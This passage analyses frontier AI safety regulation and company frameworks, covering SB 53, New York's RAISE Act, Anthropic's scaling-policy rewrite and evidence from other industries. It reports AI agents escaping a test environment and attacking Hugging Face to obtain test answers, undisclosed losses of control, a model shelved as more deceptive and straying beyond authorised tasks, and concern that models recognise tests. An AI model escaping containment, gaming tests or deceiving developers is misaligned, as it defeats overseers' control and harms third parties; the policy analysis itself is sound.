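SB 53 does not require a developer to keep risk below any set level or to take reasonable care. The committee's analysts wrote that it "does not prescribe any particular standards" for the disclosures and requires developers only to explain whether and how they manage catastrophic risks. A framework could have an executive review the test results and then decide whether to release the model, without naming any result that would rule out a release. The Legislature found that collective safety will depend partly on developers "taking due care", but no operative section requires it.

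SB 53's duty to follow the framework is stricter than the rest of the law. It has no exception for good faith or reasonable effort, so a company that promises a test and doesn't run it is in breach. Like the EU Code's limit on risk, it is a duty to achieve an outcome that the company itself defines. But the EU's AI Office can reject a developer's justification for its limit, whereas SB 53 gives no Californian agency that power.

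The company can also change its framework. It must publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days, but the law does not expressly require it to wait for publication before acting on the new version. A company could apparently loosen a threshold, release a model that exceeded the old one, and publish the change weeks later. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) treats the ease of updating a policy as one of the law's main weaknesses.

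Defenders of SB 53 see it as a way to gather evidence. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, argue that acting too early could entrench bad rules, while waiting could leave the public exposed. The law lets companies design their own practices but makes them disclose evidence that government bodies can check. Singer and colleagues call it a first step and want California to strengthen its capacity for evaluation. Before the bill passed, legislators removed a requirement for independent audits from 2030.

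The developer in the test case could therefore release its model in California. If its estimate of 1 in 100 came from an assessment under its framework, its transparency report would have to summarise that result, and a public claim that the risk was low would probably break the ban on false statements. Few companies would want to publish an expected toll of 10,000 deaths a year, so publicity might restrain the developer more than the fine. But the developer decides which assessments its framework requires, so it could avoid this publicity by never asking its staff for an estimate.

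SB 53 protects employees who assess these risks if they report a "specific and substantial danger" to the Attorney General. But if the company had followed its plan and described it honestly, it would not have violated the law, so the Attorney General could do little with the report under SB 53.

### New York's release ban

In June 2025, New York's legislature passed a stricter law, the *Responsible AI safety and education act* (New York State Senate, 2025), or RAISE Act. It barred large developers from deploying a frontier model if this would create an "unreasonable risk of critical harm", where critical harm meant at least 100 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion of damage. It also required them to implement appropriate safeguards against such a risk. The Future of Privacy Forum's *TFAIA RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2025) describes the ban as strict liability. The ban, like SB 1047's,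 did not refer to how hard the developer had tried.

The act became law in late 2025. In January 2026 its sponsor, Senator Andrew Gounardes, introduced a bill to replace the whole article. The new article, published by the New York State Senate (2026), omits the release ban and the duty to implement safeguards. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in March, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). It takes effect on 1 January 2027.

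| | RAISE Act as passed | RAISE Act as amended | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release with an unreasonable risk of critical harm | Forbidden | No rule | No rule |
| Safeguards | Must be appropriate to prevent unreasonable risk | Whatever the framework promises | Whatever the framework promises |
| Content of the plan | Reasonable protections that would appropriately reduce the risk | A detailed account of how the company handles ten subjects | An account of how the company approaches ten subjects |
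| Incident reports | Within 72 hours, including some events that harm nobody | Within 72 hours, mostly for events that cause harm | Within 15 days, mostly for events that cause harm |
| Maximum penalty | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million |
| Court orders to stop a violation | Yes | Not provided for | Not provided for |

The new article still prohibits deploying models in one case. A large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York unless it has filed a current disclosure statement and paid its share of the regulator's costs. The statement gives the company's names, addresses, main owners and contact people. Operating without one can cost $1,000 a day.

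New York's law kept some advantages over California's. A new office within the state's Department of Financial Services will administer it and can add reporting and publication requirements. Developers need the office's agreement to depart from quarterly summaries of internal risk, whereas developers in California can set their own schedule. Neither state requires outside audits, although MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* notes that the original New York bill did. Illinois has since enacted a law of the same type, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

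### How much the plans promise

These laws hold companies to their own plans, so how much they require depends on what the plans say. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, scored the frameworks of twelve companies that had promised at a 2024 summit in Seoul to publish one. They used 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as nuclear power and aviation. The criteria fall into four equally weighted groups, which cover identifying risks, analysing them, treating them and governing the process.

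A framework scored from 0% to 100% on each criterion, with 0% meaning it did not mention the subject. A firm promise scored higher than a statement that the company "may consider" something. One researcher did the first scoring for three of the groups and another did it for the fourth. Two more then checked all 780 scores for consistency.

Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with OpenAI at 33% and a median of 18%. A company that copied the best provision for each criterion from the twelve frameworks would have scored 51%, so most companies could promise far more by adopting what others already promise. Copying would help less with risk analysis, where the best provisions combined would have scored only 28%. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept, and many used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without explaining how to measure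 them.

Several companies also judge their risk relative to that of competitors. Stelling and colleagues warn that this use of marginal risk could let standards fall across the industry. Seven of the twelve frameworks scored zero on internal audit.

The scores measure a company's documents, not its conduct. A firm with sound but unwritten practices scores badly, and a firm can score well while breaking its promises. xAI, for example, released Grok 4 without the report on evaluation results that it had promised in its framework. The criteria also cover whether a commitment exists but not its quality, so a company earns credit for any threshold, even one too high to catch a dangerous model.

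The benchmark also lowers the scores, because it deliberately holds a young industry to the practices of much older ones. It comes from an earlier proposal led by Siméon Campos, one of the study's authors. SaferAI, the organisation behind the study, had also helped to write G42's framework, which came third. None of this explains the gap between 18% and 51%, since the 51% figure uses only provisions that companies had already written.

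### The incentive to promise less

SB 53 lets the state fine a company for breaking a promise in its framework, but not for leaving the promise out. Suppose a framework contains 40 specific promises, the company has a 5% chance of missing each one in a given year, and the Attorney General discovers half of the misses. On average, the state will catch one violation a year, which could cost the company up to $1 million. If the company's lawyers reword 30 of the promises as things the company "may consider", the average falls to one violation every four years, even if its precautions stay the same.

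A million dollars matters little to a company of this size. A lawsuit also brings bad publicity and costly demands for documents, but vaguer wording in the plan reduces those risks too. A larger fine would give companies more reason to keep their promises, but also to make fewer of them. Legislators can stop companies from promising too little by setting a minimum content for the plan. The RAISE Act as passed did so, because a plan without "reasonable protections" would have breached the law.

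It is hard to show that companies have already responded in this way. Stelling and colleagues found that some had weakened their frameworks without clear justification. xAI's draft framework included specific capability thresholds, and Grok 4, released in July 2025, exceeded them on cybersecurity tests. The final framework, published in August, left out the thresholds. But SB 53 was not yet law, so its penalties cannot be the main explanation.

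Anthropic's conduct fits the incentive more closely. In December 2025 it published a Frontier Compliance Framework alongside its existing Responsible Scaling Policy, which Stelling and colleagues scored because it was the more comprehensive of the two. A company with two documents can keep its more ambitious promises in the one the law does not oblige it to follow. But Anthropic may only have wanted a document that matched the statute's list of subjects. Its voluntary policy also carries legal risk, because the ban on false statements covers anything a developer says about managing catastrophic risk.

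Other pressures discourage companies from weakening their safety plans. SB 53 requires them to justify material changes publicly, which Stelling and colleagues found they often failed to do voluntarily. Developers that signed the EU Code need a fuller plan for Europe anyway, so an unusually thin Californian version would invite questions about the difference.

### The first disputes

In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said it was the company's first model to reach "high" for cybersecurity risk under its Preparedness Framework (Fortune, 2026). Under the framework, OpenAI may not release such a model without safeguards against that risk. OpenAI listed several safeguards, including automated monitoring and a programme that gives trusted users access to advanced capabilities.

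The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged days later that OpenAI had nevertheless broken its framework and therefore SB 53. According to Fortune (2026), the framework also requires safeguards against a "high" model going rogue, for example by deceiving its developers or sabotaging safety research. The group said OpenAI did not appear to have put these in place. OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework and that the extra safeguards were needed only when high cyber risk occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy. But it conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had tried to clarify it in the safety report published with the model.

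The dispute shows how hard it is to enforce a rule that the regulated company wrote. Courts often read an unclear contract against the party that drafted it, but SB 53 contains no such rule for frameworks and only requires courts to construe the act itself liberally. A company that benefits from ambiguity in its framework has little reason to write more precisely. Stelling and colleagues note that what counts as a violation of a framework remains legally unclear.

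In July 2026, AI agents running on OpenAI's experimental models escaped from a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, for about two and a half days. The agents accessed five customer datasets, and Hugging Face concluded that they were trying to get the answers to a cybersecurity test. State officials said that the attack fell below SB 53's reporting threshold (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*). Senator Wiener blamed Newsom for not accepting his original draft.

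The RAISE Act as passed would probably have required a report within 72 hours, because its list of incidents included a model acting on its own initiative in a way that showed an increased risk of critical harm. Its release ban exempted models that a company was still developing or evaluating, so it would not have applied.

On 16 November 2026 California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the attack. The *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI knew its models were dangerous, missed signs that agents had already escaped, and "failed to comply with its own internal policies". The last allegation resembles a breach of SB 53, but the title page cites two older laws, on unfair competition and public nuisance, rather than SB 53. The unfair competition law forbids unlawful practices of any kind, so a breach of SB 53 could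 still enter the case that way.

The older laws offer remedies that SB 53 lacks. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the state wants court orders to end the practices, the surrender of any profits from them, and $2,500 for each violation by each defendant. At that rate, the state would have to prove 400 violations by one defendant to match SB 53's maximum penalty for a single breach. But if the nuisance claim succeeds, California will have a way to stop dangerous testing even when a developer has followed its published plan.

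In August, OpenAI acknowledged that its models had bypassed the controls meant to isolate them. It said it was building more isolated test environments and adding monitoring, and that the attack had not affected customer data or its services. The state also alleges that OpenAI admitted to investigators more than 80 losses of control during testing but had publicly disclosed only 27. If so, the public did not get a complete account from SB 53's reports.

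### The federal picture at the end of 2026

At the federal level, frontier developers have so far made only voluntary commitments. President Trump and the companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026, according to *What's In A Name?* (2026) by the law firm Arnold & Porter. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's term for all AI. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due a month later, so auditors may at first have little to check a company against except its own plan.

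The revised FRONTIER Act, a bill by Representative Lori Trahan, would go further by creating a regulator in the Commerce Department and letting the government block dangerous models. But the bill would set no binding federal safety standards, according to the newsletter Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). The bill, which Congress has not passed, would leave stronger state laws in place.

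An earlier text of the bill addressed two weaknesses of SB 53. It required Congress's audit office to report every year on whether AI auditors remained independent of the companies they audit, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the bill. It also changed the definition of a reportable incident. In the U.S. House of Representatives' *The FRONTIER Act*, stolen parameters and loss of control count even if nobody is hurt, so OpenAI would probably have had to report the Hugging Face attack.

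## Pause commitments replaced by goals and risk reports

Laws such as SB 53 hold a developer to its own safety plan, so a developer can change its duties by rewriting the plan. The best-documented example is Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework first published in September 2023. Until February 2026, Anthropic promised to hold back any model it could not make safe enough. It then replaced that promise with public goals and regular risk reports.

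### The old promise and its exits

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), the last version before the rewrite, described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without "safety and security measures that will keep risks below acceptable levels". This was a duty to achieve an outcome, although Anthropic itself decided what level of risk was acceptable.

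Anthropic put the promise into practice through capability thresholds. For example, a model crossed one if it could significantly help people with a basic science degree to make and use biological weapons, and it then needed the safeguards of AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3). Anthropic had to show that attackers with realistic resources were highly unlikely to consistently get dangerous help from the model, and that the model's parameters were well protected against most thieves. If the company could not show that a model was well below a threshold, it would treat the model as having crossed it. Doubt therefore counted against release, as under a reversed burden of proof. But the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, made these judgments.

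Under the policy, Anthropic could use interim measures that gave the same assurance if the safeguards were missing. If it had no such measures, it would withdraw the model and offer a less capable one, or delete the parameters if it could not secure them. It would also pause training any model at least as capable until its security was good enough. Anthropic expected to withdraw or delete models only rarely.

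A footnote allowed Anthropic to lower the required safeguards if a competitor passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent measures and so posed a serious risk to the world. Anthropic reasoned that it would then add little to the total risk. If it did so, it would acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to act. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis published by the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), trace how this clause widened from the 2023 version, which covered only an "extreme emergency", such as a clearly bad actor scaling so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent.

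Anthropic could also amend the policy, with the approval of its board and after consulting its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects most of the board. Anthropic's public log of changes (2026) shows that it did so several times before the rewrite. In October 2024 it dropped a fixed safety buffer between its tests and the thresholds, after admitting that it had not designed its tests in one area to establish that buffer. The same update extended the interval between full rounds of testing from three months to six. Anthropic had finished one round three days late, and argued that rushed testing gave worse results. In May 2025, the month it first activated ASL-3, it changed the standard so that it no longer required protection against theft by employees with access to the systems that process a model's parameters.

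### What replaced it

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) took effect on 24 February 2026. It separates Anthropic's own plan, which the company expects to carry out whatever its rivals do, from more demanding industry-wide recommendations. Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". By July it had revised the text four more times without restoring the old promise. The table compares version 2.2 with Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July.

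| | Version 2.2 (May 2025) | Version 3.4 (July 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Central promise | No training or release of models capable of catastrophic harm unless safeguards keep the risk acceptable | Public goals, regular Risk Reports and safeguards at least as strong as those already in place |
| If safeguards for a dangerous model are missing | Equivalent interim measures, or else withdrawal, deletion or a pause in training | No fixed consequence, except in two scenarios that depend on rivals |
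| If a rival has weaker safeguards | Anthropic may lower its own | Anthropic need not adopt the stronger safeguards it recommends to the industry |
| Who decides | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | The same two, plus the board and the trust if the decision rests heavily on rivals' risks |
| Outside review | A yearly check that Anthropic followed its procedures | The same check, plus reviews of some Risk Reports |

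The biggest change concerns models that could dramatically speed up AI research. Version 2.2 required at least "ASL-4" security for them, meaning protection against theft by states. Version 3.4 recommends roughly this level to the industry, calling it SL4 after a scale devised by the research organisation RAND. It also recommends that developers make "a strong argument", similar to a safety case, that nobody could use or steal such a model to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic itself plans to fund ambitious security research, log and analyse all its critical development work, and publish what it finds. It commits to discussing whether it meets the recommended standard, but not to meeting it.

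Anthropic did not lower its existing safeguards and still promises protections at least as strong as ASL-3, including filters that block help with chemical and biological weapons. According to Williams and Freund, the rewrite changed the starting point for future safeguards. Anthropic used to start from a high level, which it could lower if rivals did not match it. It now starts from a lower level and adds safeguards if rivals have them or if it has a clear lead. The rewrite also dropped radiological and nuclear weapons from the list of risks without explaining why.

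### The roadmap and the Risk Reports

The Frontier Safety Roadmap lists what Anthropic hopes to achieve in security, alignment, safeguards and policy. Anthropic's policy describes these as public goals and "not hard commitments". Anthropic says it will try not to weaken goals simply because it cannot reach them, and it must report those it misses.

Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) follows one goal from start to finish. In February the company set itself a deadline of 1 January 2027 to become at least as good at finding ways around its chemical and biological filters as the hundreds of outsiders in its bug bounty, which pays people who report such weaknesses. It was only moderately confident of success. It then built an automated system, compared it with the bounties it ran on its biological filters between April and September, and recorded the goal as complete on 6 October.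 Because the goal had a deadline and a measurable result, it resembled an outcome duty more than the word "goal" suggests. But Anthropic chose the target and judged for itself whether it had met it, and would have faced only some embarrassment if it had failed.

Anthropic's Risk Reports come out every three to six months and cover every publicly available model and some that the company uses only internally. Anthropic must assess the residual risk from each threat and then explain whether the benefits justify the overall risk. It must acknowledge a significant risk even if it thinks it adds little to the risk that rivals already create, and it must disclose noteworthy departures from the safeguards described in an earlier report. This process duty is demanding, and Williams and Freund know of no other frontier developer that explains its decisions to proceed in such a structured way.

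The value of these reports depends on the strength of their arguments. A central claim of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) is that it is "very unlikely" that a model has severe misalignment throughout its behaviour that nobody has noticed, where misalignment means pursuing goals its developer did not intend. Anthropic gives four arguments for this, each supporting only the conclusion that such misalignment is "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". Together, weak arguments can make a strong one if they are independent, but not if a single mistake would undermine them all. Anthropic lists one such possible mistake among the report's limitations, which is that its models may recognise tests more often than the company believes.

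### Why Anthropic changed the policy

Holden Karnofsky, the Anthropic employee who led the rewrite, and the company give overlapping reasons for the change. One is that if Anthropic paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic concedes that this situation has not yet arisen, and the footnote in the old policy already allowed for it. Williams and Freund answer that relying on the footnote would have rewarded the company for arguing that its own added risk was small even when it was not.

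Another reason is that one company might be unable to meet the highest requirements. Anthropic's (2026) announcement of version 3.0 cites RAND's judgement that SL5, the top level on RAND's security scale, is "currently not possible" and will probably need help from national security agencies. This supports the argument less than it seems to, because the recommendation that replaced Anthropic's commitment is for SL4, one level down. Nine months before the announcement, the company had called its required safeguards "achievable with sufficient investment and advance planning". But it had not yet defined ASL-4 in any detail, so it may have underestimated the difficulty.

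Karnofsky's third argument is that the old policy discouraged honest assessment. Declaring that a model had crossed a high threshold could trigger a very costly pause, so assessors had a reason to conclude that it had not, and the evidence was often ambiguous enough to allow this. For example, Anthropic's models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests were not enough to show that it was high. A large laboratory trial did not settle the question either. In that case Anthropic took the cautious course and activated ASL-3.

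The incentive is easier to see in AI research. On 10 February 2026 Anthropic announced that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold for automating an entry-level researcher's work. It added that ruling this out was becoming "increasingly difficult" and required more subjective assessments than it would like. If the model had crossed the threshold, Anthropic would have had to explain how it had reduced the risks from misaligned goals to acceptable levels. Two weeks later, the rewrite removed that threshold and kept only a much higher one. Anthropic published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model anyway. But the bias Karnofsky describes exists because the company judges its own models. Independent review would have been another remedy, though Anthropic says no well-established organisation does this.

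### What critics made of it

Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, accepted that admitting the change early was better than silently breaking the promise later, but he objected that people had relied on the promise. Many who worried about AI risk had treated the policy as a compromise that let Anthropic keep developing AI because it would stop if it failed its own conditions. In an earlier exchange, Evan Hubinger of Anthropic had told a sceptic that the conditions under which the company "commits to pausing" were very clear. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, said that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy was binding.

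Hubinger said in his defence that he had described where the lines were, without promising that they would never move. Habryka called the old policy "obviously unworkable" and did not want Anthropic to keep it, but he thought the company should answer for having made the promise. Sam Bowman of Anthropic replied that the company had misjudged how the political environment would develop, and that the new commitments still had weight because outsiders could verify more of them. Mowshowitz concluded that there were now "no commitments, only statements of intent". He promised to admit publicly that he was wrong if Anthropic ever paused for an extended period at significant cost to itself.

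Williams and Freund were negative about the rewrite at first but became more positive. They think that dropping the pause commitment makes Anthropic more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks, because doing so would have damaged its reputation more with the commitment in place. They expect less alarm if Anthropic discloses a high risk in a Risk Report and justifies the release anyway. They also fear that other companies will weaken their promises without becoming more transparent. But they had always doubted that Anthropic would really pause, and they prefer an honest policy to a promise that the company would not keep. They wanted the policy to include cheap, unconditional commitments, such as minimum staffing for the roadmap's goals.

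Anthropic's account of its old policy complicates their preference for honesty. The company credits the policy with pushing it to develop better filters against chemical and biological misuse, because employees had to treat the filters as a requirement for launching a model. The promise was therefore effective in ordinary cases, even though the company might not have kept it in an extreme one.

### Marginal risk and who must approve it

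Anthropic defines marginal risk analysis as arguing that its systems' risks are relatively lower given the risks that other AI systems unavoidably pose. The strength of this argument depends on the kind of harm. Suppose two rivals each run a 1 in 100 yearly risk of catastrophe, and a third company is considering a model with the same risk. If the accidents are independent, for example because each model might escape its own developer's control, the third model raises the yearly chance of at least one catastrophe from 1.99% to 2.97%. The third company adds almost its full 1 in 100, so its rivals' conduct does not excuse the risk it adds.

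The result changes if the risks overlap. If terrorists could get the same help from any of the three models, the third adds almost no risk. But each company can then argue the same of its own model, so a 1 in 100 risk remains and no company takes responsibility for it. HSE avoids this problem by holding each employer responsible for the risks it controls.

If Anthropic finds that the industry's overall risk is high and uses marginal risk to justify going ahead, its Risk Report must also compare the company's models and safeguards with those of its competitors and explain how the comparison affected the decision. The report must describe any benefits of continuing and what Anthropic has done to alert the public and encourage regulation.

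The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer normally approve a Risk Report, then inform the board and the trust. If marginal risk plays "a major role" in the decision, the board and the trust must both explicitly approve the report. According to Fortune's October 2026 article on Anthropic's filing to go public, the trustees may not directly hold company stock, so they have less to gain from a release than the executives do. Since April 2026 the trust has also been able to demand an external review of a Risk Report, and it must approve the reviewers.

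This is the strongest internal check in the new policy, but it has two gaps. The policy does not specify who decides whether marginal risk played a major role, so the executives may decide this themselves. The trust's approval also applies to the Risk Report, which does not accompany every new release, and it is unclear whether the trust must approve the report before a model goes on sale.

### When Anthropic must still delay

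Version 3.4 commits Anthropic to delaying development in two scenarios, both involving "highly capable" models. A model qualifies if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if the pace of AI progress doubles, plausibly because AI has automated research. In Anthropic's example, the effective computing power behind its models grows ninefold a year at baseline, so a doubled pace would mean 81-fold growth. In July it clarified that the threshold would not be met if AI tools only kept progress steady when it would otherwise have slowed.

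In the first scenario, Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon develop such a model. It must then delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained. In the second, it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, and it must delay until its own safeguards are at least as good as theirs. If even one close rival has poor or unknown safeguards, neither scenario applies. The commitment therefore lapses in a tight race against a reckless competitor, when the total risk is likely to be highest.

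Anthropic also promises to make a significant effort to match any better safeguard that a rival adopts, if it can do so at similar cost, but it need not delay anything in the meantime. It says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases.

### Rivals in OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's frameworks

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, as revised in April 2025, resembles Anthropic's old footnote but adds more conditions. OpenAI may lower its required safeguards if a rival develops or releases a system with similarly dangerous capabilities but without comparable protection. It must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and conclude that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change and keep its own safeguards more protective than the rival's. The condition about overall risk should prevent OpenAI from lowering its safeguards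 where risks are independent, since an extra model then adds nearly all of its own risk. But the minimum level of protection is set relative to the rival's, so it falls whenever the least careful rival lowers its standards.

The 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework presents some safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry, as Anthropic's policy now does. Google DeepMind states that its adoption of the framework's protocols may depend on whether other organisations adopt similar ones. Unlike OpenAI, it does not list conditions it must meet before relying on this clause.

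### The decisions of autumn 2026

In September 2026 OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Reuters, in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, quoted the company's safety chief, Saachi Jain, as saying that the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal reported that it was more deceptive and had trouble staying within authorised tasks. OpenAI gave up the planned release because of the test results, regardless of how much effort had gone into the model.

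The decision is weaker evidence of why OpenAI complied. Two months earlier, agents running on its experimental models had attacked Hugging Face, so the company had reason to fear lawsuits and regulators as well as a breach of its own standards. OpenAI's sacrifice was also limited, because it released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) that the company had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. He said that no incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic also paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety measures could keep up with development, as Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*.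 Amodei still considers a halt to AI development infeasible and undesirable, but he wants the industry to slow down and proposes legislation that would include speed limits on AI that improves itself.

Amodei described these steps as voluntary and unilateral. They show that a company can hold back after dropping its promise to do so, but nothing he announced obliges Anthropic to hold back for longer or to sacrifice more by doing so. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project, in *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'*, estimated that the training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, or about 6% of a six-week delay. The effect may be small partly because Anthropic's smaller-scale research continues during the delay. Better security once training starts could still reduce the risk in ways this estimate does not measure.

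The delay is also a weak test of Mowshowitz's prediction, since six weeks is hardly an extended period. The pause on general releases has no fixed end, so it could become a stronger test if it lasts.

Twelve days before the announcement, critics had issued a public statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026) reports that the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on AI risk, and its chair, Max Tegmark, condemned the company for racing towards AI that can build itself. The statement's organisers cited Anthropic's decision in February to drop unilateral commitments to pause. The Next Web reported that the signatories ranged from safety researchers to people who want faster AI development, and the organisers counted more than 1,000 signatures within a week. Anthropic had filed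 to go public in October, so it had commercial reasons to care about its reputation. But Amodei had called for a slower pace in an essay that autumn, before the statement appeared, so public criticism cannot explain the whole change of direction, though it may have affected the timing or size of the delay.

### The test case under the old and new policies

Suppose the developer in the test case had adopted version 2.2. With a residual risk of 1 in 100 a year, it could hardly claim that its safeguards kept the risk acceptable, so under the policy's central promise it would have to hold the model back, however hard it had tried. It could avoid this only if a reckless rival was about to pass the same threshold or if it persuaded its board to amend the policy. The detailed rules were less strict than the promise. They allowed deployment once the ASL-3 safeguards were in place and the model was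 far enough from the next threshold, and they did not require an estimate of the remaining risk.

Under version 3.4, the same developer could proceed in most circumstances. It would have to acknowledge a significant risk in its Risk Report and explain whether the benefits justified it. Because Anthropic weighs benefits and harms from the perspective of the world at large, a developer that believed its model would speed up medical research enough to save 20,000 lives a year could argue that this outweighed 10,000 expected deaths. That forecast would be as hard to check as the risk estimate, and the same executives would approve both.

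If the developer instead relied on the risks posed by its rivals, it would need the approval of its board and trust. The trustees could refuse based on the risk calculation alone if only this model could cause the accident. If the model was highly capable and the developer had a clear lead, it would have to delay until it could make a strong argument that the risk was contained, and its own risk estimate would make that almost impossible.

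The public might never see the figure of 1 in 100. Version 3.4 requires an assessment of the risk but not a number, and the main claims in Anthropic's August report use phrases such as "low" and "very unlikely". The company may also redact the public version but must disclose that it has done so. At least 200 employees must receive the full report, but they would see the figure only if the report included it.

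## Evidence from other industries

SB 53 and Anthropic's Risk Reports both rest on the idea that a company becomes safer when it has to assess its dangers and write down what it will do about them. Governments have relied on the same idea for decades in food processing, chemical plants and military aviation, and researchers and accident inquiries have examined the results. In some US states, plants required to write such plans released fewer toxic chemicals, at least for a few years. But a British air force plane with a finished safety case caught fire in mid-air, killing everyone on board.

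### When regulators ask for a plan

Regulators can tell a company which equipment to use, set a result that it must achieve, or make it write its own plan. Coglianese and Lazer (2003), in *Management-Based Regulation*, call the third approach "management-based". Such a rule typically requires a company to identify its hazards, choose controls and monitor whether they work, but lets it decide how. Some of these rules also require the company to follow its plan, as SB 53 does.

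According to Coglianese and Lazer, a regulator can set an outcome duty if results are easy to measure, and can prescribe a method if companies are alike and their technology is stable. The case for planning rules is strongest when neither condition holds.

American meat inspection shows how a regulator comes to impose duties of effort. Inspectors used to look at and smell carcasses, a method known as "poke and sniff" that does not detect bacteria. Laboratory tests do, but plants sometimes have to ship the meat before the results arrive. In 1996 the US Department of Agriculture therefore told meat and poultry plants to find the points in their production where they could control contamination, set a limit for each point and record whether they stayed within it. Regulators call this system hazard analysis and critical control points (HACCP).

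Frontier AI resembles meat processing in that nobody can measure safety outcomes in time and the technology changes quickly. These conditions make it attractive to require firms to plan for safety, but Coglianese and Lazer warn that the same conditions make such rules hard to enforce. A regulator that cannot measure safety will struggle to tell a good plan from a bad one.

How much it has to enforce depends on the company's own interests.

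| Does the company expect to gain from planning? | Once it has a plan, does it pay to carry it out? | What the regulator must enforce |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Nothing |
| No | Yes | Planning |
| Yes | No | Carrying out the plan |
| No | No | Planning and carrying out the plan |

Coglianese and Lazer think the bottom row is probably the most common. They also show that enforcing plans can discourage companies from making them. Suppose a company believes that planning has a 10% chance of revealing a change that would save it $1 million. The expected gain is $100,000, so the company will plan if planning costs less than that. Now suppose the regulator can force it to act on what it finds, and planning also has a 10% chance of revealing a measure that helps only the public and costs the company $2 million. The company now expects to lose $100,000, so it is better off not planning. Karnofsky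 made a similar argument about Anthropic's old policy, under which finding that a model was dangerous could trigger a costly pause.

The early years of HACCP show how hard it is to enforce both planning and action. The Food and Drug Administration could visit each fish processor only once a year, and in about half of the visits the production line it had chosen to inspect was not running. Three years after the rule took effect, most fish processors still had plans that broke it. The Department of Agriculture had inspectors in every meat plant, but most could judge only whether a plant followed its plan, not whether the plan was any good. When the department reviewed 47 plants in depth in 2000 and 2001, it found significant violations in 44, 42 of which had incomplete hazard analyses.

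Food became safer in the same period. The department found *Salmonella* in meat and poultry 10% to 60% less often than before, depending on the product. Illnesses from the seven foodborne bacteria that the US government tracked fell by 23% between 1996 and 2001. Coglianese and Lazer stress that these before-and-after figures do not exclude other causes. The department also set limits for *Salmonella* and *E. coli* and tested for them, so the improvements cannot be attributed to the plans alone.

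The evidence on chemical accidents has the same weakness. After a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed more than 2,000 people in 1984, the United States required companies that handle dangerous chemicals to analyse what could go wrong and write operating procedures to prevent it. Damage claims in the chemical industry fell by 40% between 1987 and 1997, but the rule for protecting workers dates only from 1992, halfway through that period.

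### Toxic chemicals in fourteen states

The best-studied planning laws began as a way to avoid an outcome duty. In the 1980s residents of Woburn, Massachusetts, blamed toxic contamination for a cluster of childhood leukaemia cases, and by the end of the decade an activist group seemed likely to win a law banning or phasing out many toxic chemicals. *Management-Based Strategies* (Coglianese and Nash, 2006) recounts how industry negotiated with the group to head off the bans, which led to the Toxics Use Reduction Act of 1989. The Act requires plants to study their use of toxic chemicals and plan how to reduce it. A state-authorised planner must certify the plan, but the plant does not have to carry it out. Thirteen other states have similar laws.

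The Massachusetts law relies on plants finding savings they had not previously looked for. To some extent they did, since about 80% of the plants in one survey reported carrying out at least some of the projects they had identified. The state partly credits the law for a 41% fall in the use of toxic chemicals between 1990 and 1999, and an 87% fall in toxic releases. But neighbouring states without such laws also did better than the national average.

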